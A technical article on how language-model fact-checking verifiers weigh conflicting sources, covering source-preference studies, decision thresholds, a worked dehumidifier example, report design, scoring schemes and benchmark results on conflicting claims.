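A language model favors some sources over others even without instructions about sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

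Repetition could overturn this order. When two social media users contradicted a government agency in separate tables, every model switched to the social media version. The same happened when one user's table appeared twice, which added no evidence. But when a single table named both users, the models kept the government's version. The models responded to repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. A more direct remedy is to remove duplicates by evidence root before the model reads the documents, provided the verifier keeps a record of who repeated what.

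A model that knows which source is better may not act on that knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, told models about two sources that disagreed and how often each had been right before. They asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which answer the evidence supported. Then they swapped the records and measured how often the answer changed with them. They also varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

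| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record, while GPT-5.4 mostly followed independent evidence. Both factors are reasonable to consider, but verifiers built on these two models could give opposite verdicts on the same documents. The test may partly explain why independence had little effect on GPT-6 Sol, since a model that always follows the better record leaves little room for other factors to change its answer. These habits can also change. For two 27-billion-parameter models, adding a written principle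 for weighing evidence to a structured list of that evidence raised the effect of the records by 39 and 47 points.

Models also respond to claims of authority that anyone can type. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" flipped 45% to 88% of previously correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a false claim more often as the stated past accuracy of its source rose, which is sensible if the stated accuracy is true. Text presented as the output of a lookup tool swayed them especially easily. A verifier should therefore get credibility information from its own records, never from the document it is judging.

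### The dispute over fixed rankings

One way to control these habits is to give the verifier a ranking of sources to follow. Zhao and colleagues include one in the instructions for their sixth layer. Official regulatory documents come first, then independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and finally personal blogs.

The argument for a ranking is that it gives the same result for the same evidence, and anyone who disagrees with a verdict can see which rule produced it. Without one, the verdict depends on the model's own preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that these preferences can completely override a document's content, vary with the context and often persist despite simple instructions. A fixed ranking also doesn't change when a false story appears on a hundred more websites.

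Ranking sources can also improve accuracy. For *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 120 yes/no questions, deliberately mixing prominent and obscure sites. Five models rated each site's authority from its address alone, then answered from the three highest-rated pages. They were 13 to 17 percentage points more accurate than when they used all ten. Ge and colleagues got a much worse result from removing unreliable pages, perhaps because Yao and colleagues chose topics on which obscure sites are often wrong. Ranking works well when the sources that disagree differ clearly in authority, as a hospital and a lifestyle blog do.

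A strict ranking works badly when two authorities disagree, because it always produces a winner, however small the difference. If one source is 95% accurate and the other 94%, the odds calculation gives the better one a 55% chance of being right. A verifier that follows the ranking would report Right or Wrong, and the reader would never learn that an almost equally accurate source disagrees. Before 2010, a ranking by type of institution would have given equal rank to China's and Nepal's figures for Everest's height. A ranking detailed enough to separate them would have had to place one government's surveyors above the other's, hiding a disagreement about what to measure.

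A general ranking also ignores the subject. Yao and colleagues measured authority with PageRank, a score based on links between websites. They note that it can rank a respected specialist blog below a news aggregator and underrate official sites that few pages link to. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although the models they tested generally ranked newspapers above individuals. They argue that no ranking is perfect in every context, partly because lobbyists can capture institutions and because people with little power may know more about their own treatment than the institution responsible for it.

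Both sides have a point. A verifier can replace the ranking with a published table of estimated accuracies for each kind of source on each kind of fact, which keeps most of the ranking's benefit without the false certainty. An airline might get 98% for its own arrival times, and a regulator might get 99% for whether it has approved a drug but less for how well the drug works. The table is as easy to inspect and challenge as a ranking, but its entries go into the odds calculation, so a small difference in accuracy has only a small effect on the result. Zhao and colleagues' instructions also allow for uncertainty, since an answer can pass the sixth layer by explaining that the evidence is too weak to choose a side and naming what is missing.

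No one knows yet whether such a table would beat a simple ranking. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question of how a system should choose its authority as unresolved, and proposes a test. Researchers would keep the competing answers the same, vary the dates and independence of the sources, and count how often the model switches sides when it should and when it shouldn't. Counting only the correct switches would give a good score to a model that believes whichever document it reads last.

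## Deciding on Conflict and reporting it

The earlier checks combine into one procedure, with Conflict as a last resort:

1. Split the claim into parts that can stand alone, and check each part separately.
2. Set aside documents about a different thing, definition or period.
3. Compare the remaining values, allowing for rounding.
4. Trace each document to its evidence root, and count each root once.
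5. Estimate how accurate the remaining sources are and calculate the probability that the claim is true. If it is high or low enough, answer Right or Wrong.
6. Otherwise, search for something that could settle the matter, such as the original record or a later correction, and repeat steps 2 to 5 with the results.
7. If the claim is still undecided, answer Conflict if each side has at least one credible source. If either side lacks one, answer Not enough evidence.

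The extra search in step 6 needs a limit, because there is almost always another document to look for. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) sets a fixed budget. After each verdict, its method either accepts the verdict or uses one unit of the budget to run a focused search and then runs the verifier again.

A program can check whether the verdict in step 7 matches how the model classified the documents. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker in which a language model marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim. The model must answer Conflict if it has marked passages on both sides, and only then. Any verdict that breaks this rule becomes "not enough information".

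The rule catches replies in which the model identifies evidence on both sides but reports only one, but the replacement verdict is often incorrect. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly concluded that a passage refuted a claim about Labor Day, yet the model gave the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". With small, easily searched collections of evidence, the system gave that verdict to 34 claims that should have been Right or Wrong. The model had complete evidence for 33 of them, and in 18 cases the program's four validation rules had overturned a decisive verdict. Returning an inconsistent reply to the model and asking it to choose again would be safer.

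### Two stricter rules

Metropolitansky and Larson asked the annotators of their news dataset to check whether conflicting evidence had a clear resolution. For example, if an article from 2020 describes China as the most populous country and one from 2021 describes India that way, the dates might explain the difference. If the conflict has a clear resolution, the annotator treats the preferred side as the evidence. Otherwise, the label is "conflicting evidence".

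The instructions forbid annotators to resolve a conflict by judging which article is more credible. That is reasonable when the question is what a set of articles supports, but it removes step 5 and so produces more Conflict verdicts. Annotators also use the conflict label when a claim has two readings and the articles support only one of them. Another rule reduces the number of Conflict verdicts, because a refuted part of a claim outranks a disputed part. Only 1.6% of the annotators' labels were "conflicting evidence", and the final label for each of the 560 claims was either Fully Supported or Not Fully Supported.

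VeriTrail's verdict prompt is stricter about when to answer Inconclusive. The model must discard conflicting evidence that can't be resolved, and answer Inconclusive only if no other evidence remains. Suppose a claim is that a factory opened in 2020 and employs 500 people, and the articles agree on the year but not on the number of employees. An annotator would choose "conflicting evidence". The model would discard the employment figures and answer Not Fully Supported, because the year alone doesn't justify the whole claim.

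In *EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026), four small language models answer a question, and a later step combines their answers and checks each claim in the result against the four originals. This step labels a claim "contradicted" if even one original answer contradicts it, however many others support it. The label is "consistent" if none contradicts the claim and at least three support it, and "uncertain" otherwise. Kumar gives a two-two split as an example of "uncertain", although under the stated rule it would be "contradicted".

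How often a system answers Conflict depends on which verdict its designer assigns to "contradicted". If the designer chooses Wrong, the system never answers Conflict, and one mistaken source can cause a true claim to be marked Wrong. If the designer chooses Conflict, one outlying source among many is enough to produce that answer. With ten independent sources that each have a 10% chance of contradicting a true claim, 65% of true claims would be marked Conflict.

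| Evidence | Procedure above | VeriTrail's annotators | EdgeJury's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable source for, an unreliable one against | Right | Conflicting evidence | Contradicted |
| A publisher's current figure for, its replaced figure against | Right | Supported | Contradicted |
| An equally reliable source on each side | Conflict | Conflicting evidence | Contradicted |

Kumar's rule makes the label "consistent" trustworthy, with a precision of 94.2% in a manual check, but it gives the user little information about the claims that fail. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also lets one refuted check outweigh all the checks that hold. This makes more sense when a claim has to pass every check, because one real counterexample refutes a general statement. A conflicting document is weaker evidence than a counterexample, because the document may be mistaken.

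### How sure is sure enough

Step 5 needs a threshold, which should depend on the cost of a mistake. Suppose for now that Conflict is the only way to abstain. An incorrect Right or Wrong costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and Conflict always costs *c*. If the claim is true with probability *p*, the average costs are:

- Right: 1 − *p*
- Wrong: *p*
- Conflict: *c*

Conflict is the cheapest answer when *c* is smaller than both *p* and 1 − *p*, that is, when

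*c* < *p* < 1 − *c*

This is a form of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. If *p* is 0.83, answering Right has an expected loss of 0.17. Answering Conflict has a loss of *c*, so the verdict is Right if *c* is 0.2 and Conflict if *c* is 0.1. If *c* is 0.5 or more, Conflict never has the lowest expected loss, because the better of Right and Wrong has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. With *c* = 0.2, the verdict is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8. The estimate matters when it is close to the threshold, as in the earlier example of a 95% accurate source against an 80% accurate one. The result there was 83%, but modest changes to those accuracies lowered it to 61%, which would change the verdict to Conflict even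 with *c* = 0.2.

One kind of mistake may also be worse than the other, as when wrongly confirming that a drug is safe in pregnancy is worse than wrongly denying it. If the penalty is 5 for a false Right and 1 for a false Wrong, the average penalty for answering Right is 5(1 − *p*). With *c* = 0.2, the verifier should answer Right only when *p* is above 0.96, while the threshold for Wrong stays at 0.2.

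Some benchmarks express the same threshold as a penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructing a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Since *t* = 1 − *c*, the penalty is 4 points when *c* = 0.2. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses this penalty to score systems that answer from retrieved documents.

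A model that is told the threshold may not follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 training stages of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions and never abstained. Moon cites a study in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored lower than a model that always abstains.

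It is therefore better to apply the threshold in code, using a probability that has passed its own calibration test on similar claims. When Moon calibrated such probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied the calibration to another, results at a 75% threshold were worse than with the simple "I abstain" line.

### Why 50% can mean two things

The probability can show that a verifier should not answer Right or Wrong, but not whether it should answer Conflict or Not enough evidence. Two strong sources that contradict each other give 50%, and so does having no sources.

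*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) calls a lack of evidence "vacuity" and conflicting evidence "dissonance". *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) illustrates the difference with pairs of numbers that measure the evidence for two answers. The pairs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each answer a probability of 50%, but (1, 1) has high vacuity and (50, 50) has high dissonance. The pair (1, 99) has as much total evidence as (50, 50), but nearly all of it supports one answer, so vacuity and dissonance are both low.

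A confident answer can hide a disagreement too. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes a benchmark claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence includes a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The benchmark labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three language models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. A verifier with any *c* above 0.04 would accept that verdict. The two findings concern different groups, so separate verdicts would arguably suit the claim better than Conflict, but a verifier that keeps only the probability cannot detect this.

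The verifier should therefore record the evidence on each side as well as the final probability. The threshold also gives a test of whether a side has a credible source. A side passes if its best source alone could justify a decisive verdict, starting from 50%. With *c* = 0.1, that source must be at least 90% accurate.

| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true | Verdict with *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
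| No documents | 50% | Not enough evidence |
| Two opposed forum posts, each 60% accurate | 50% | Not enough evidence |
| Two opposed agencies, each 95% accurate | 50% | Conflict |
| One 83% accurate source for, none against | 83% | Not enough evidence |
| A 95% source for, an 80% source against | 83% | Not enough evidence |
| A 98% source for, a 91% source against | 83% | Conflict |

The last three rows have the same probability, but a reader should respond to them differently. If the only source is 83% accurate, a second source might settle the question. If a source that is 98% accurate disagrees with one that is 91% accurate, the reader already has two good sources and needs to find out why they differ.

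### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that the Fenby 12, a fictional dehumidifier, removes 12 litres of water a day at 30 °C and 80% humidity. The verifier finds four documents about the current model.

| Document | Litres a day | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's data sheet, March 2026 | 12 | At 30 °C and 80% humidity |
| Online shop, May 2026 | 12 | Same wording as the data sheet |
| Magazine test, June 2026 | 6.1 | At 20 °C and 60% humidity |
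| Laboratory test, July 2026 | 9.4 | At 30 °C and 80% humidity |

The magazine tested the machine in cooler, drier air, so its result neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The laboratory used the conditions in the claim and measured 9.4 litres. Rounding can't explain the difference, because "12 litres" covers only 11.5 to 12.5, and allowing an extra 2% for measurement error doesn't extend that range to 9.4. The shop copied the data sheet, so the two share an evidence root.

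The only remaining sources are the maker and the laboratory, which disagree. If the verifier starts at even odds and estimates that each is 90% accurate on such figures, the probability that the claim is right is 50%. A further search finds no correction and no other test. With *c* = 0.2, a source must be at least 80% accurate to count as credible. Both sources meet that threshold, so the verdict is Conflict.

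Each row of the next table changes one document and leaves the other three as they were.

| Change | Probability that the claim is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Conflict |
| The laboratory measured 11.8 litres | 99% | Right |
| The laboratory tested at 20 °C | 90% | Right |
| A second, independent laboratory report of 9.5 litres replaces the shop's page | 10% | Wrong |
| An owner's test, 75% accurate, replaces the laboratory's | 75% | Not enough evidence |
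| The maker retests the machine and corrects its figure to 9.5 litres | 1% | Wrong |

Deleting the shop's page would change nothing, but replacing it with an independent test turns Conflict into Wrong.

### What to put in the report

The word "Conflict" alone leaves the reader to repeat the search. A useful report gives both values, their sources and dates, the likely cause of the difference, and what would settle it. For the Fenby 12, it could be:

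> The answer is Conflict. The maker's data sheet (March 2026) gives 12 litres a day at 30 °C and 80% humidity, but a laboratory (July 2026) measured 9.4 litres under the same conditions. An online shop also gives 12 litres, but it copied the data sheet. The laboratory tested only one machine, which may have been faulty, but we found no evidence of this. A second laboratory's test of several machines would probably settle the question.

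The report should present the likely cause as a guess unless a document supports it. It should also mention anything the sources agree on. Both figures here are above 9 litres, which may be all a buyer needs to know.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a way to generate part of such a report. Their method, CLUE, explains a language model's uncertainty by pointing to the phrases that agree or disagree. It has three stages:

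1. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
2. It uses the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases that influenced the answer, and a language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It gives the three most influential pairs to the original model, which states a verdict and explains how they affect its certainty.

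Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations matched the model's actual uncertainty by inserting random words into the claims and evidence. A faithful explanation should tend to mention the words that changed the uncertainty most. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and its mention in the explanation was slightly negative for all three models in the main test, from −0.03 to −0.13. With CLUE, it was about 0.01 to 0.10, which is better but still weak.

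Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one from the ordinary prompt. Depending on the criterion, they put a CLUE explanation first 67% to 78% of the time and the ordinary prompt's explanation first 24% to 34% of the time. Random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time, so CLUE's 68% on overall quality is close to chance.

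CLUE's pairs of conflicting phrases would be useful in a Conflict report because they show the reader exactly where the disagreement is. But CLUE explains why a model is unsure, and a model can be sure even when its sources disagree, as the panel was about face masks. CLUE also needs access to the model's internal workings, and its explanations don't cover who published each passage or when.

Readers seem to want that information. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on claims. One group saw explanations made with CLUE's method, another saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. All three groups found the underlying evidence most useful. Participants rated explanations of uncertainty as more helpful than no explanation, but their trust in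 the system didn't change. The researchers had deliberately left out the sources' names, and participants tried to judge the sources' reliability themselves. A Conflict report should therefore name each source and quote or link to the relevant passage.

### Scoring claims on which sources conflict

Anyone who builds a benchmark or trains a verifier also has to decide how to score these claims. Each option encourages different behaviour.

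| Treatment | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| Drop the claim | Ignoring conflict, since recognising it earns nothing |
| Accept either Right or Wrong | Picking a side, even without evidence |
| Give partial credit for Conflict on any claim | Answering Conflict whenever a claim is hard |
| Send it to a person | Passing on hard claims, unless review has a cost |

The simplest option is to drop the claim, as SimpleQA Verified did with many questions whose sources disagreed. This suits a test of memory, but in a test of verification it removes the claims needed to check whether a system can recognise conflict.

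Accepting either answer is fair if both have good support, but a verifier that guesses without reading anything also gets full credit. The scorer should at least check that evidence supports each accepted answer. *A²Search* (2025) does this for questions with several possible answers by having four language models judge whether the evidence supports each candidate. People agreed with 64% of the candidates accepted by at least one model and 99% of those accepted by all four, but requiring all four to agree cut the share of candidates accepted from 27.3% to 4.6%.

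Partial credit can make Conflict a safe answer. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, an incorrect one earns nothing, and Conflict earns 0.8 on any claim, which is equivalent to *c* = 0.2. A verifier that is right 75% of the time, but can't identify which of its verdicts are doubtful, earns 75 points on 100 claims by answering Right or Wrong and 80 by answering Conflict every time.

Training can push a model to abstain even when it could do better by answering some of the claims. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a common reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes points away for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes all answers less likely, including those the model would get right. Once the model rarely answers, it gets almost no signal to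 start again. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training appears to be working.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model trained with a fixed penalty learns only one threshold. It proposes making the model always answer and state its confidence, and rewarding it for both accuracy and calibration. The threshold is applied only when the system is in use, so it can be changed later.

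Another remedy is to give credit for Conflict only when human reviewers have confirmed an unresolved contradiction and the verifier cites a credible document on each side. *Veri-R1* (2025) similarly gives full credit in its training reward for "support" or "refute" only if the model also finds all the reference evidence. Extending this condition to Conflict would make it harder for the verifier to use that answer to avoid a decision, because it would have to show the contradiction.

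**Sending the claim to a person** is the best option when a mistake would be expensive, and the cost of the review can determine *c*. Metropolitansky and Larson estimate that human annotation cost $2.41 per news claim. If an incorrect verdict costs $20 and the reviewer is always right, *c* is about 0.12, and a claim with a probability of 0.83 should go to the reviewer. But reviewers do make mistakes. Agreement among the five annotators in that study was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers should also be able to answer Conflict, because some disputes have no answer yet.

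## How well current verifiers recognise conflict

In recent tests, language models that could answer Conflict rarely gave that answer for the right claims. This is partly because the models overlook contradictions, and partly because the tests also label some claims "conflicting" when no sources contradict each other.

### Four models with the evidence supplied

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on 300 claims from AVeriTeC. They deliberately included 45 conflicting claims, a much larger share than in the full dataset. To keep search failures from affecting the results, they gave every model the same evidence for each claim, usually eight passages. These included the questions and answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had written for that claim, along with passages on related topics from other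 claims.

The simplest verifier was a single judge, a model that read the packet once and chose one of four verdicts. Another took a majority vote over five readings by the same model, with the passages in a different order each time. The most elaborate was a Tribunal, in which several models argued over quotations from the evidence. The table shows how many claims of each kind each verifier got right.

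| Verifier | Supported, of 105 | Refuted, of 105 | Not enough evidence, of 45 | Conflicting, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |
| Tribunal with Qwen 3.5 9B | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 |

The totals also show that the verifiers answered Not enough evidence on many of the conflicting claims they missed. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave that answer on 151 claims. It was correct for 38 of them, 59 were supported, and the remaining 54 must have been refuted or conflicting. Since the model got 73 of the 105 refuted claims right, at most 32 of the 54 were refuted, so at least 22 were conflicting. By the same calculation, Nemotron gave this answer on at least 23 of the 45 conflicting claims, the Tribunal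 in the table on at least 18, and Gemma on at least 13. The true numbers could be much higher.

The smaller Qwen model answered Not enough evidence on only 93 claims, and we can't tell from its totals how many of those were conflicting. It also gave 50 incorrect verdicts of other kinds, so it may have picked a side more often.

A more cautious model does not appear to be better at recognising conflict. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages from other claims, the small Qwen model still gave a verdict other than Not enough evidence on 43 of the 300 claims. The larger one did so on only 21, but it had recognised only one conflict, compared with seven for the small model. Part of that gap could be chance. The comparison may also favour the small model, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with it. They also compressed all the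 models to four bits per parameter and switched off their reasoning output.

The Tribunal's failure is more surprising, because it is designed to look for evidence on both sides. A model called the Advocate searches the evidence for the strongest case for the claim, and another called the Challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both must back each finding with exact quotations, and a program checks that the quotations appear in the passages. A third model, the auditor, reads the quotations without being told what they are supposed to prove and judges whether they show the whole claim to be true, false or neither. The program keeps a finding only if the auditor agrees with the model that proposed it. The verdict is Conflict if findings survive on both sides and nothing in the evidence resolves the disagreement.

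Pavlíček and colleagues ran six versions of the Tribunal with different models in the roles. Excluding abstentions, the six versions returned 958 verdicts, of which only two were Conflict. Both were wrong, and no version labelled any of the 45 conflicting claims correctly.

The auditor's strictness is probably only part of the explanation. About half of the proposed findings passed the audit. If every conflicting claim had produced one finding on each side, and each finding had an independent 50% chance of passing, about 11 of the 45 claims would have ended in Conflict. More likely, the evidence for many of these claims does not include both a passage that supports the whole claim and another that refutes it.

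### Program rules that check the verdict

In their companion study, Pavlíček and colleagues tested the program rules described earlier, which check a single judge's verdict against the passages it cites. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, the small Qwen model got 71 verdicts right without the rules and 65 with them. Answering Refuted every time would have got 66 right.

The rule about conflict did not cause the loss. The next table covers all 293 claims in the test, 193 of them from two Wikipedia datasets. Each rule changed the verdicts it rejected to Not enough evidence.

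| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Right before | Right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources must establish who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| A cited passage must point the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict requires evidence on both sides, and the reverse | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The first rule caused most of the errors because the program applied it to any claim that contained a reporting verb such as "said" or "declared". For example, the program misread "states" as a verb in a claim about Nigeria, "35% of revenue goes to states", and tried to identify who had stated it.

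The conflict rule could do little harm, though, because the model had given no correct Conflict verdicts for it to overturn. Only six of the 100 AVeriTeC claims were conflicting, and the model recognised none of them. When it had to find its evidence in a large archive of web pages, it recognised one of the six. A search agent that chose its own queries recognised two, but made about ten times as many model calls.

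Rules like these need testing with each model. Pavlíček and colleagues tried ten models on one fixed set of evidence packets, leaving out the rule about who said what. With the remaining rules, one model gave four more correct verdicts and another gave fifteen fewer. The second model often marked a claim as supported but also marked its evidence as covering too little of the claim. In 27 cases, the model's verdict contradicted the labels it had given the passages. The labels pointed to the correct verdict in 19 of those cases, so a program that followed the labels would have done better than one that switched to Not enough evidence.

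### Commercial models and shared tasks

All of these models are small by current standards. Larger commercial models were tested in a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same hidden test. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on six teams that checked 352 claims, each combining text with at least one image. They used the same four verdicts as AVeriTeC. The table shows the share of each class that the three best teams and the organisers' baseline got right.

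| System | Main model | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The other three teams also scored zero on conflicting claims. But only about seven of the test claims (2%) were conflicting, so HUMANE's score of 0.29 means two correct answers. A system that generally recognises 30% of conflicts would miss all seven about one time in twelve. The teams also had few examples to work with, about six conflicting claims in the training data and one in the development set.

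A system could correctly answer Conflict and still score zero here because it had found different documents. A correct verdict counted only if the system had also retrieved enough of the reference evidence, with a threshold of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test therefore provides no evidence that the commercial models of 2025 recognise conflict well, but it can't establish how badly they do, and stronger models have come out since.

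The second AVeriTeC shared task had more conflicting claims but weaker models. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that every system had to use open-weight models, run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. Of the 1,000 test claims, 17 (1.7%) were conflicting. Two of the seven teams each got one of these right, and the rest got none.

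Some teams removed Conflict and Not enough evidence from their systems' possible answers. This is a reasonable strategy for winning, since a system that never answers Conflict loses at most 1.7 percentage points. Another team predicted both verdicts from how similar the retrieved texts were in meaning, and scored zero on both. Similarity is a poor way to detect contradiction because two passages that disagree about a date can be nearly identical otherwise.

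The winning score in the second AVeriTeC task was 33%. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a winning score of 63% in the first. The second task restricted the models and judged their evidence differently, so the drop doesn't mean that fact-checking systems got worse. Systems did poorly on conflicting claims in both years.

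### Tests in which Conflict is not an answer

CoVer, the system for social media posts, scores much higher, but it always answers Supported or Refuted. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ContraNote, a dataset they built from Community Notes, the feature that lets users of the social network X add context to posts and rate each other's notes. They selected 33,686 posts that some notes called misleading and others said were not. They labelled a post Refuted if users had rated at least one critical note helpful, and Supported if most of its notes were favourable and users had rated all the critical ones unhelpful.

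CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, but about 81.5% of the posts in the dataset are Refuted, so a system that always gave that answer would be nearly as accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was only 64.5%. If *r* is the share of Refuted posts it got right and *s* the share of Supported ones, and the test had the same mix as the dataset, then

0.815*r* + 0.185*s* = 0.860 and (*r* + *s*)/2 = 0.645

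The solution is about 0.99 for *r* and 0.30 for *s*. CoVer therefore rejected roughly 70% of the posts it should have supported. Its design explains much of this, because a Supported verdict has to pass an extra check and a Refuted one doesn't. CoVer also answers Refuted when the best evidence is insufficient.

On a second task, CoVer had to identify which notes deserved priority. The two possible answers were equally common, and its accuracy was 88.5%. However, Zhang and colleagues list users' helpfulness ratings among the information CoVer keeps about each note, and the correct answers in ContraNote come from the same ratings. Unless the researchers hid these ratings during the test, part of CoVer's high score may come from having access to them.

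CoVer also scored 88.4% on the CONFACT claims for which people had confirmed that the sources conflict. The baseline, as with the majority vote in Ge and colleagues' own tests, is answering No every time, which scores 82.2%.

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a different skill, whether a model can recognise when its documents can't support an answer. They trained four open-weight models to write out their reasoning in a fixed order before answering a question. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant. It then assigns the whole set to one of Cattan and colleagues' five types, such as outdated information or conflicting opinions. Finally, it either answers with citations or refuses.

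The benchmark has 736 questions, and refusal is the correct response to 128 of them. The main score is F1 for refusals, which is high only if the model both refuses and answers when it should. Without training, no model scored above 0.429, while a model that refused every question would get about 0.30. After training, every model scored at least 0.826. The trained models did about as well with a 40-word prompt as with a 1,965-word one, so they had learned the procedure.

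This is good evidence that training can stop a model from answering without support. But a refusal corresponds to the verdict Not enough evidence. When the documents report conflicting opinions, the model is supposed to answer and describe the disagreement, so a high refusal score doesn't show that it can recognise conflict. Another part of the evaluation checks whether each answer suits the type of disagreement, which is closer to what a verifier has to do.

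CLAIRE's score is still the closest measure of detection alone. This search agent for Wikipedia ranked about one in four pairs of statements in the wrong order.

### What the label "conflicting" covers

AVeriTeC's fourth class combines conflicting evidence with cherry-picking, and Akhtar and colleagues introduce the dataset with an example of cherry-picking. In November 2020, the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

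These figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different years. Emissions fell by about 12% between 2007 and 2017, and a 3.4% rise would reverse only part of that fall. Under the definition used here, the verdict should be Right, with a note about 2018, but a verifier that gave this answer would lose a point on AVeriTeC.

The mismatch is clearest in Pavlíček and colleagues' test of 300 claims. Their prompt told each judge to answer Conflict only if some passages establish the claim, others contradict it, and nothing, such as a correction, a later date or a different subject, resolves the disagreement. It also told the judge to answer Refuted if any part of a compound claim was false. These instructions are sensible, but AVeriTeC's annotators had used the broader label. If only 20 of the 45 claims involved a real contradiction, a perfect verifier that followed the prompt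 would score 20. The small Qwen model's seven would then look mediocre rather than very poor, assuming its correct answers were among those 20.

QuanTemp, a benchmark of claims about numbers and dates, broadens the label in a different way, by putting fact-checkers' ratings such as "mostly true" under Conflicting. A politician's claim that unemployment is 4% when every source gives 4.3% could end up in that class, although the sources agree. A verifier could learn to score well on the class by recognising small inaccuracies, without comparing two sources.

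ContraNote has a related problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common disagreement between its notes, at 33%, was over whether the post needed a note at all, which users can dispute even when they agree on every fact.

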